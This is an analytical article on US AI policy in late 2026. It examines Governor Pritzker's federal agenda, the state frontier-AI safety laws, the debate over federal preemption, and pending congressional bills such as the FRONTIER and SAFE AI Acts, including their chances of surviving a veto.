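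Pritzker asked Congress to make data centers efficient, which would not necessarily reduce their total power use. Engineers often measure a data center's energy efficiency by dividing its total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computers. A center that uses 100 megawatts for computing and 20 for cooling and other needs has a ratio of 1.2. If it halves the 20 megawatts, its total use falls from 120 to 110 and its ratio falls to 1.1. But if its owner then doubles the power used for computing at that new ratio, the total rises to 220.

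Energy and water savings can also conflict. Evaporative cooling often needs less electricity than mechanical cooling, but it uses up water. A federal standard that covered only energy could encourage data centers to use more water where it is scarce. Pritzker's proposal mentions both, but Congress would have to decide how to balance them in different climates.

The Illinois counterpart is the POWER Act, a bill in the state legislature. It would make data centers pay for their own energy and the infrastructure to generate it, and disclose their water use, according to CBS News. They would also need wastewater and efficiency permits from the state's environmental agency. The NRDC Action Fund says data centers would have to pay into funds to keep energy affordable, protect wildlife and address pollution in disadvantaged communities.

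The bill's Senate sponsor, Chicago Democrat Ram Villivalam, wants to stop data centers from raising other customers' utility bills. The Fulcrum reported that opponents fear the bill could hold back economic growth in Illinois. A developer could build in a neighboring state instead, taking jobs and tax revenue with it. A federal standard would weaken this objection because the same minimum would apply in every state.

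Hundreds of people rallied for the POWER Act at the state Capitol on 18 November (Dougherty, *‘Time is up’*, 2026), but talks broke down during the legislature's fall session (Dougherty, *Data center inaction*, 2026). Villivalam was sponsoring a second bill that environmental advocates called "skinny." Negotiations were still stalled on 4 December, and a short session in January was the last chance to pass the POWER Act (Gopal, *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, 2026).

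Pritzker was asking Congress for data center rules that his own state had not yet agreed on, although Democrats control its legislature. Some local rules exist. In March, Aurora began requiring developers to submit studies of a data center's noise, water use and energy needs. CBS News called the city's ordinances the strictest in Illinois and possibly in the country.

Congress had meanwhile passed an infrastructure law known as BAAJA, which Trump had signed by early December. The law requires data centers to pay for upgrades to the power grid, while Pritzker's proposal deals with how much energy and water they use.

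The Senate soon moved to narrow it. On 3 December it passed, by unanimous consent, a bill that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access, telecommunications or similar services, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate advocacy site. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption could cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT and Claude, although it says the effect is uncertain. If the exemption does cover them, it would spare some of the AI companies whose growing demand for power helped make grid costs a political issue. The House was due to vote the following week, probably on 8 December.

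### "Might be willing": Trump, 2028 and the next six months

At the launch, a reporter asked Pritzker how realistic it was to expect Trump to sign any of the agenda. Pritzker replied that the president "might be willing to talk to Democrats" and to compromise, because voters had given him a "mandate against his policies." He thought Trump might agree with some of the proposals but did not name any in his answer.

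Trump's earlier comments on AI offer little support for this. When he signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws, he complained that companies should not have to seek approval in states such as "Illinois with Pritzker, who's a totally unreasonable person," according to The Center Square's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’* (2025). A president can sign a bill that a political enemy supports, so the insult matters less than their disagreement over policy: Trump wanted a single national source of approval, while Pritzker wanted states to keep their own rules. They may find it easier to agree on data centers, since Trump had signed a law that makes some of them pay for the grid, although it was part of a larger package on energy and infrastructure.

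Senator Duckworth relied less on Trump's goodwill. She wanted Democrats to send him bills and "dare him to veto them." Her example was a bipartisan housing bill that he had neither signed nor vetoed. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law without the president's signature after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session. This worked for the housing bill because it had overwhelming support in both parties. An AI bill would need the same support to become law if Trump vetoed it.

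The reporter who asked whether the agenda was really meant for the next Democratic president compared it to a "Project 2029." The name refers to Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation think tank's conservative plan for a new Republican administration, published before the 2024 election. Reed also called the agenda "somewhat similar" to Project 2025.

Some of the proposals support Pritzker's answer that the agenda was about the next six months. It asks for federal help to reopen a beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, and full funding for the Brandon Road project, a barrier near Joliet meant to keep invasive carp out of the Great Lakes. These would be odd choices for a plan written only to win a national election. The AI proposal fits his answer less well because it has no draft text, agency or budget. Six months from the launch is early May 2027, which would give the new Congress about four months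 to write and pass a law.

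## November 2026: should a federal law replace state laws?

Pritzker's condition that Congress should not override state AI laws put him at odds with much of the technology industry. On 9 November, five days after he published the agenda, WTTW News reported that Megan Stokes, state policy director at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois act, would both rather avoid 50 different sets of AI rules. Stokes sees the variety of state laws as the problem, while Didech blames the federal government for leaving the states to write them.

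### The industry's case

Stokes was concerned that states would adopt conflicting laws on frontier models, chatbots and particular uses of AI such as education or therapy, and that compliance would become costly. CCIA returned to the subject on 1 December with a review of the year's state AI bills. Jones noted in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026) that nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 had considered such bills. CCIA also objected to bills that would make developers broadly liable for what users do with AI.

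In a statement accompanying the review, Stokes called "a consistent national approach" essential. She did not mention preemption, but a national approach cannot be fully consistent if every state may add to it.

Different definitions can be costly even when the rules are light. Suppose one state's chatbot law covers any program that holds a conversation, and another's covers only programs that act as a friend or partner. A company that sells a math tutor has to work out whether each law applies, and may need warnings in the first state but not in the second. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) calls this inconsistency, more than any single rule, the central problem for start-ups. A company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. A large company can spread the legal costs over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up has far less revenue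 to cover them.

### The Chamber of Commerce's figures

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has tried to estimate the economic cost of state rules (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). It started from a study of Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination by the Common Sense Institute, a pro-business think tank. The institute projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030 because of the law, and that productivity there would fall by 1%. Using an economic model, the Chamber estimated that the same fall in productivity nationwide could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030.

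These figures estimate the cost of strict rules, not the cost of a patchwork of state laws. If every state had Colorado's law, companies would face a single set of rules, and a federal law with the same duties should cost about as much. Colorado also replaced those duties with weaker ones in May 2026, before the original duties were due to take effect on 30 June. The state and national estimates also fit together poorly, since they imply $175,000 of lost output for each lost job in Colorado but only about $75,000 nationally.

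The Chamber's survey of small businesses is more relevant. It found that 65% were concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI rules. A third said they would use less AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. The survey shows that owners are worried, but it doesn't measure how much differing laws have cost them.

Crenshaw and Richards also cite compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses in California, which include the costs of new privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as rules on algorithms. They argue that the 29.2 million small businesses in other states would face significant costs to operate nationwide, and that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. Most coffee shops would be exempt, because California's privacy law generally covers a business only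 if it has annual revenue above about $26.6 million, buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

### How many bills became law?

The Chamber's article stresses that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025. Most of those bills failed. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 new laws in 38 states that year. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 1,200 bills for 2025, and the firm counted 145 laws. By these counts, about one bill in eight to ten passed.

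Counts of state AI bills for 2026 vary by source and date. The National Conference of State Legislatures had found over 800 bills by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Engine reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for the whole session.

Many AI bills place no duties on private companies. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme was the government's own use of AI, with 223 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) identified 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect AI in the private sector, about a fifth of the total other trackers reported. In its breakdown by subject, bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% and bills on chatbots 3.8%.

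Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Republicans controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in eight of the fourteen states, and Democrats did in the other six.

Over the same period, legislators retreated from broad laws like Colorado's. Governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed several such bills as too hard on the industry, Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Chamber's model therefore covers a kind of law that states were abandoning, while Stokes's concern about chatbots was becoming more realistic.

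### How many laws conflict?

None of these trackers counts conflicts between laws. In the strict sense, two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both, and the frontier-model laws do not seem to conflict in this way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours obeys both laws. New York had also amended its act to bring it closer to California's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The Illinois audit is an extra duty, but the other two laws do not forbid it.

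A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it can follow the strictest state's rule on each point. It still has to file paperwork with three states.

Differing state laws can be harder to follow for companies that sell consumer products. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company that sells therapy software directly to patients in a state without such a rule can obey both states' laws, but it has to know where its customers are and either maintain different versions or withdraw from some markets. Each new state law adds to this work. The industry's argument is therefore stronger for chatbots, teaching software and therapy software than for frontier models.

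A federal law on frontier models would do little about this. The House draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Most of the laws Stokes was worried about that didn't target frontier models regulate use.

### The states' case

Didech told Capitol News Illinois that federal inaction had left states with "no choice but to try to fill in the gaps." His preference for a federal law depends on its strength, because one much weaker than the Illinois act would leave those gaps open.

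The state attorneys general took a similar position. They opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025, and 26 of them asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework in September 2026. The two positions are consistent because the attorneys general objected to losing state protections before Congress had provided any of its own. A state senator made the same complaint in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a 2025 article on the New York State Senate's website, writing that Congress had "done almost nothing" about public concerns but was considering a ban on state action.

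Congress has sometimes displaced state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reduced federal control of the airlines and stopped states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services." Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that the 2025 moratorium was broader than this precedent because it covered almost any state law on AI models or systems. An equivalent law for aviation would have barred state rules on airplanes in general. The precedent supports displacing state rules on particular subjects where Congress thinks regulation does more harm than good. It is a poor guide to AI safety, where most members of Congress who have proposed bills, in both parties, want more federal oversight.

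### Where the two sides agree

The Chamber accepts that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws, and it supports "common-sense, targeted regulations" on AI. Didech accepts that one good federal law would be better than 50 state laws. Both positions would be compatible with a federal law on catastrophic risk that left general state laws in place.

Agreement is also growing on what such a law should contain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds a consensus forming that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. It finds the same priorities in the three state laws, in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and in international approaches. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls mandatory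 transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

Audits are more divisive. CCIA and NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the Illinois act partly because of them, while the act's supporters consider them its main advance. The other major dispute is whether a state may add new duties after Congress has acted, which a federal law could leave unresolved even if it copied the whole Illinois act.

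### How a federal standard could replace state duties

The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws already allow for a future federal standard. Their interoperability provisions let a developer meet some state duties by following federal rules instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same three steps in each state:

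1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The state then treats compliance with the federal standard as compliance with the matching state duties. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

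The third step could give federal guidance more force than it has under federal law. Guidance documents are usually not legally binding, but a developer that chose one under the Illinois provision would violate Illinois law by not following it.

State officials decide what counts as "substantially equivalent," and the phrase leaves them considerable discretion. In Illinois, the emergency management agency decides in consultation with the attorney general. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services approves the federal alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In California, the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports, decides.

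The provisions differ most in what they can replace. California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting. New York also wants copies of what the developer sends to the federal government, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Illinois can also accept a substitute for its rules on safety frameworks and audits, but under the Illinois General Assembly's text a federal standard must pass three tests at once:

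- Its rules on reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois.
- It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.
- It must require independent third-party audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, under rules at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

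The audit test is slightly odd because, read literally, it requires a federal audit to check incident reporting, which Illinois' own annual audit does not cover. The state audit covers the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk, but incident reporting is in a separate section.

The White House accord of September 2026 would not pass. It calls for outside audits but does not require companies to report incidents to any government.

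Morrison Foerster thinks the provisions may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state laws, because state officials would have a way to reduce conflicts with federal law. The provisions offer no such protection against an express preemption clause, because if Congress bars states from enforcing their frontier AI laws, Illinois has no duties left for a federal standard to replace.

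### A worked example: testing without an audit

Suppose Congress passes a law that takes effect in January 2028. It requires large developers to test each frontier model for catastrophic risks before release and to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, but it does not require an annual audit. A developer with revenue of $600 million in 2027 plans to release a model in Illinois in March 2028.

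**Under a federal ceiling** that bars all state rules on frontier model safety, the company tests its model and reports incidents to the federal agency. Illinois can no longer require it to publish a safety framework or transparency report, or to hire an auditor. Unless the federal law requires the company to publish its test results, the public may learn less about the model than it would have before Congress acted. The state's whistleblower rules might remain in force, depending on the wording of the clause that bars state rules, because a court could treat them as employment law.

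If Congress set a narrower ceiling that barred only state rules on testing, Illinois could probably keep its audit, because the audit checks whether a company followed its plan and does not tell the company which tests to run.

**Under a federal floor**, the company must comply with all of both the federal law and the Illinois act. It can use one set of tests for both governments and summarize the results in its Illinois transparency report. But it has to send incident reports to the federal agency, the state emergency agency and the state attorney general, and it still needs the audit.

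**Under the interoperability provision**, the company would ask Illinois to accept the federal law in place of the state duties. It could do so only if Congress had left the Illinois act in force, so the provision supplements a federal floor. The federal law passes the test on incident reporting and might pass the one on catastrophic risk, but it fails the one on audits, so the emergency agency cannot accept any of it. The company must still meet every Illinois duty, including filing separate incident reports.

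California and New York could accept the federal reports even though the federal law has no audit, because their provisions concern only incident reporting. Illinois would let a federal law replace more of its duties than the other two states would, but this law would replace none of them.

The last column below shows what would change if Congress added an equivalent audit to the law, Illinois accepted it and the company opted in.

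| Duty | Broad federal ceiling | Federal floor | Floor with a federal audit that Illinois accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | To the federal agency | To the federal agency and Illinois | To the federal agency |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Yes, under Illinois rules | Yes, under federal rules |
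| Send Illinois summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Unclear |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state agency's costs | No | Yes | Probably |

The unclear entries come from the wording of the act. A company that opts in complies with the act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. If the federal law did not require a published framework, Illinois could argue that the state's requirement to publish one still applied. The company could answer that the state had already accepted the federal law as equivalent.

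The House draft of June 2026 would have had the opposite problem from the law in this example. It included regular outside audits, through what the Institute for Law & AI describes as a system of independent verification organizations, but it gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does. If Congress had passed the draft without its preemption clause, California could probably have accepted its reporting rules, but New York and Illinois, which have a shorter deadline, could have refused them.

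### Should Congress pass safety rules first?

Some advocates want Congress to leave preemption out of the first AI safety law. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that the dispute over state powers could keep rules with broader support from passing. He works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for both federal and state safety laws, and acknowledges a direct stake in the outcome.

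Knapp says the feared patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality," because a few states are in effect setting national standards. The three frontier laws are similar, which supports his argument. But one of his examples, a New York law on disclosing AI-generated performers in advertisements, is unrelated to frontier models and is the sort of separate state rule that the industry complains about.

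Pritzker also argues that preemption loses votes. He writes that more than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, and that lobbyists were starting to see that voters disliked preemption. The Washington Examiner reported in June that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, opposed federal preemption too, calling it a "non-starter."

But preemption also attracts votes, because the industry and many Republicans want it in return for accepting federal duties. If Democrats offer the duties without preemption, these Republicans have less reason to support a bill, and Trump has less reason to sign it. Knapp's plan would work only if the members who dislike preemption outnumber those who would abandon the bill without it.

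Even if Congress says nothing about state laws, companies can ask courts to find implied preemption. In *Geier*, a federal car safety standard defeated a claim under local law even though the statute had a savings clause. To preserve stricter state rules, Congress would therefore need to state that developers must obey them even when federal law allows more freedom. Such a clause would settle the dispute in favor of a floor, so the industry would probably fight it as hard as it fights for a ceiling.

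Delay would place a fairly small burden on frontier developers as long as only three states have similar laws. The burden would grow if Michigan, Massachusetts or Connecticut added different duties. Companies already face many more state laws on chatbots, but a frontier safety bill would not remove those laws, even with preemption. Congress could address chatbots in a separate law.

Waiting would also provide better evidence about audits. The first public audit reports under the Illinois act may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Congress could pass a federal floor now and decide after those reports whether to require audits nationally or stop states from requiring them. A ceiling passed in 2027 without an audit requirement would end the Illinois requirement before it had produced any public reports.

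## November and December 2026: what the new Congress could pass

On 6 November, two days after Pritzker published his agenda, Reuters reported that congressional Democrats were preparing many AI and data center bills for January. They wanted to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, and shield consumers from the electricity costs of data centers, according to the report as republished in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). By 4 December, the party was arguing that AI was developing so fast that it required action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

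Some of this matches what Pritzker asked for, but Congress was not necessarily following him. The main House bill on testing dates from July, and the members who announced a second plan in November did not mention him. His clearest support in Congress came from Illinois Senator Duckworth and Senator-elect Stratton, who had stood beside him at the launch.

### Who wants what

Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely Senate majority leader, said on 5 November that protecting consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities. In the House, Lori Trahan plans to push a bill to have independent experts evaluate leading AI models against safety standards. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, told Reuters that she would also pursue a law clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways. Liability was not among the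 digital proposals that WTTW News found in Pritzker's agenda.

Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could police AI developers.

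Pritzker left open who would enforce federal AI rules, and El-Sayed would give that job to a new agency. The agency could hire specialists and would not have to fit AI safety around older duties. But it would take time to set up, and its independence would depend on how freely the president could dismiss its leaders.

Bernie Sanders went furthest. He declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause in advanced AI development, in addition to the ban on superintelligence he already supported, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). His declaration has no legal effect, because only the president can invoke federal emergency powers. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also called for a pause. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told the magazine it was uncertain whether the federal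 government had any legal mechanism to mandate an industry-wide pause. She thought restraints were more likely to come from product liability law and tighter chip export controls.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would be open to a pause that was verifiable and "truly global," including China, but thought this unlikely. He preferred strong regulation in democracies, combined with export controls and better security at AI labs to slow China down.

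### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed House plan is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June 2026 House draft. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. The update may change some of the July bill's terms.

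The July bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Developers could redact the report to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks too, including those from models they use only internally.

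*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue could owe $90 million for a single violation after 90 days, while in Illinois it might owe only $1 million. The maximum federal fine would take more than 60% of that developer's daily revenue, but less than 1% of the daily revenue of a company that brings in $60 billion a year.

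The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The under secretary would license *independent verification organizations* to assess the largest developers. An organization that did poor work could lose its license. The under secretary would also write rules on the organizations' conflicts of interest, their funding and the minimum content of an assessment. These rules would supply the audit standards that Illinois lacks.

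The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Illinois act allows a developer with a weak framework to pass an audit, and federal minimums could prevent that.

Much would therefore depend on one official, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the job in a single line of its definitions section. If the bill became law in 2027, a Trump appointee would choose the person who wrote the rules. The Commerce Department had already missed deadlines in Trump's own order on state AI laws, and it might work no faster on rules he disliked.

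Enforcement would depend less on the administration. The US attorney general could sue over violations, and so could any state attorney general who opted into the system. If the Justice Department ignored a breach, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul could sue the developer. He could enforce the duty to report incidents, for example, but not write the missing rules on frameworks or license the verifiers.

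The July bill conflicts with Pritzker's main condition. It would preempt state safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The group also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Illinois protects employees who report violations, and a federal law that displaced the whole Illinois act could remove that protection without replacing it. Whether the updated bill satisfies Pritzker depends mostly on what Trahan does with the preemption clause.

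### The SAFE AI Act

On the day Trahan released her update, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

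The bill would let states adopt stronger protections, as Pritzker asked. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling." Illinois could keep its annual audit, and Connecticut could adopt the stricter rules its Senate leaders want. Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Her support is notable because the White House had helped stop a frontier AI bill in Utah earlier in 2026.

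The plan would also give the government a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Neither the Illinois act nor the June draft includes such a power. Illinois can punish a developer for breaking the rules but cannot take a dangerous model out of use. The authority would be narrower than a licensing system, because developers could release models without permission and the government could step in only if the danger met the legal test.

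That test would be difficult to write. If it required proof that a model was about to cause mass casualties, officials might have to wait until it was too late. A looser test would let an administration use the power against a company for political reasons. The members promised "due process" along with strong oversight, which would presumably let a developer contest an order. A developer would want a hearing before it shut down a model, while officials facing an imminent attack would want to act first and hold it afterward.

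The sponsors also promised civil penalties, though their announcement gave no amounts. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Beyer said the three were still consulting experts and the House committees responsible for AI, so the details could change before they introduced a bill.

### Older bills on testing and emergency shutdown

A year before the midterms, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed federal testing of AI systems. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a mandatory program that tests the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behavior. The department runs the national laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so it has experience with dangerous technology and classified information.

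Developers that did not comply with the Senate bill would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure as a maximum, so a court could fine a very large company much more under the Senate bill.

Testing under the Senate bill is partly a way to find out what to regulate. One of the bill's purposes, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options include licensing, a new agency and nationalization. The department would also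 have to study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence.

This order has an advantage over writing detailed rules immediately, since METR's reviews of Anthropic had shown how hard it is to judge the risk even with a company's cooperation. But it would be slow. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the recommendation would arrive in mid-2028, during a presidential election campaign, and Congress would then have to pass a second law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

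Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had opposed the June draft, introduced a bipartisan bill in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu said the bill was necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm." A shutdown order works best on a model that runs on its developer's computers. If the public has downloaded it, the downloaded copies will keep running after the developer shuts down its own.

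*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties had considered introducing a separate AI safety bill in mid-September. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders its minimum terms. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a floor that lets states go further. The Illinois act would not meet the first demand because companies write their own safety plans. The July FRONTIER Act comes closer on standards but does not meet the demand on state laws.

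All bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but each bill will need a new number and have to start again in committee.

### Which of Pritzker's proposals have a bill behind them?

AI safety has by far the most support in proposed legislation. The data center plans overlap only partly with Pritzker's request, and Democrats did not include a general privacy law among the priorities they described to Reuters.

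| Pritzker's proposal | Closest plans in Congress | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act | July bill with a November update; outline |
| AI testing | Independent evaluation in the FRONTIER Act; Hawley-Blumenthal bill | July bill with a November update; bill from 2025 |
| AI monitoring | Incident reports in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act | July bill with a November update; outline |
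| Efficient use of energy and water by data centers | A combined data center bill from Representative Greg Landsman; Schumer's plans on energy costs | Planned |
| Durable privacy laws | Not among the priorities reported by Reuters | The 2022 privacy bill could be a starting point |

The match on monitoring is loose because a duty to report incidents covers only the problems a company finds, while a duty to monitor would require it to look for them. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed one, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have even less to report.

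Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy into one "mega" bill for the next Congress, Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December. Water use is part of Pritzker's request, but limiting electricity costs is different from requiring efficiency. A law could protect households by making data centers pay for their own power lines without limiting how much power they waste. An efficient data center could still raise local bills if it was large enough.

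### Counting the votes

Democrats could pass an AI bill in the House without any Republican votes. They have 260 seats, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come, and a majority of the full House is 218, so a bill could pass even if more than 40 Democrats voted against it.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where ending debate normally requires 60 votes. This lets a minority block a bill that most senators support, a tactic called the filibuster. The Democratic caucus has 56 seats, so it would need four Republicans.

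Trump could then veto the bill. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from his administration. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
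| Democratic caucus | 260 to 262 | 56 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority |
| Republicans needed to pass it | 0 | 4 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | 28 to 30 | 11 |

The Senate is again the bigger obstacle. An override would need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Trump could block it by keeping 34 of his party's 44 senators, even if every House member voted to override.

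These figures assume that no Democrat defects, which seems unlikely given how the party split over the June draft. For each Democrat who voted to uphold the veto, one more Republican would have to vote to override it. Absences could help, because an override takes two-thirds of the members who vote. If ten Republican senators stayed away, the other 90 would need only 60 votes for an override, and four Republicans would be enough. A senator unwilling to defy Trump openly could therefore help the bill by missing the vote. Absences would not help end a filibuster, since that takes 60 votes however many senators attend.

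By early December, at least five House Republicans had sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released the SAFE AI outline or helped to found a new AI safety caucus. They were Obernolte, Maloy, Erin Houchin of Indiana, Scott Franklin of Florida and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Even if all five serve in the next House and vote to override a veto, Democrats would need at least 23 more Republicans. Some of the five had also backed a bill with preemption and might not support one without it.

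The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 shows that Republicans will sometimes protect state AI laws. It is weaker evidence that they would override a veto, because in 2025 senators were only deleting a provision, whereas an override would impose duties on AI companies over the president's objection.

Democrats could change the Senate rules by simple majority, either exempting AI bills from the filibuster or abolishing it. They could do this even if five of their 56 senators voted no. The change would make it easier to get a bill to Trump's desk, but overriding a veto would still take 67 votes. It might also make those votes harder to get by angering the Republicans Democrats would need.

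Reconciliation, the budget procedure that Republicans tried to use for the moratorium, also avoids the filibuster. It is poorly suited to AI safety because each provision has to be mainly about spending or revenue. Congress could use it to give a testing center more money, but a requirement to hire an auditor would probably not qualify. Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too.

### Bills that Trump would find hard to veto

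Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that have to pass every year. The annual defense bill is the obvious choice. To block an AI provision in that bill, Trump would also have to reject its military pay and weapons programs.

In December 2020, Donald Trump vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans defied him to save the defense bill, though they would not have done so over internet law alone.

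That precedent is encouraging for Democrats, but in 2020 Trump was the one demanding an unrelated provision. If Democrats added an AI law to a defense bill, Republicans could accuse them of holding up military funding and might vote to uphold a veto on those grounds. The bill's negotiators would also have to accept the provision. In 2025 they left out the ban on state AI laws after attorneys general of both parties objected, and a disputed safety law could be left out too.

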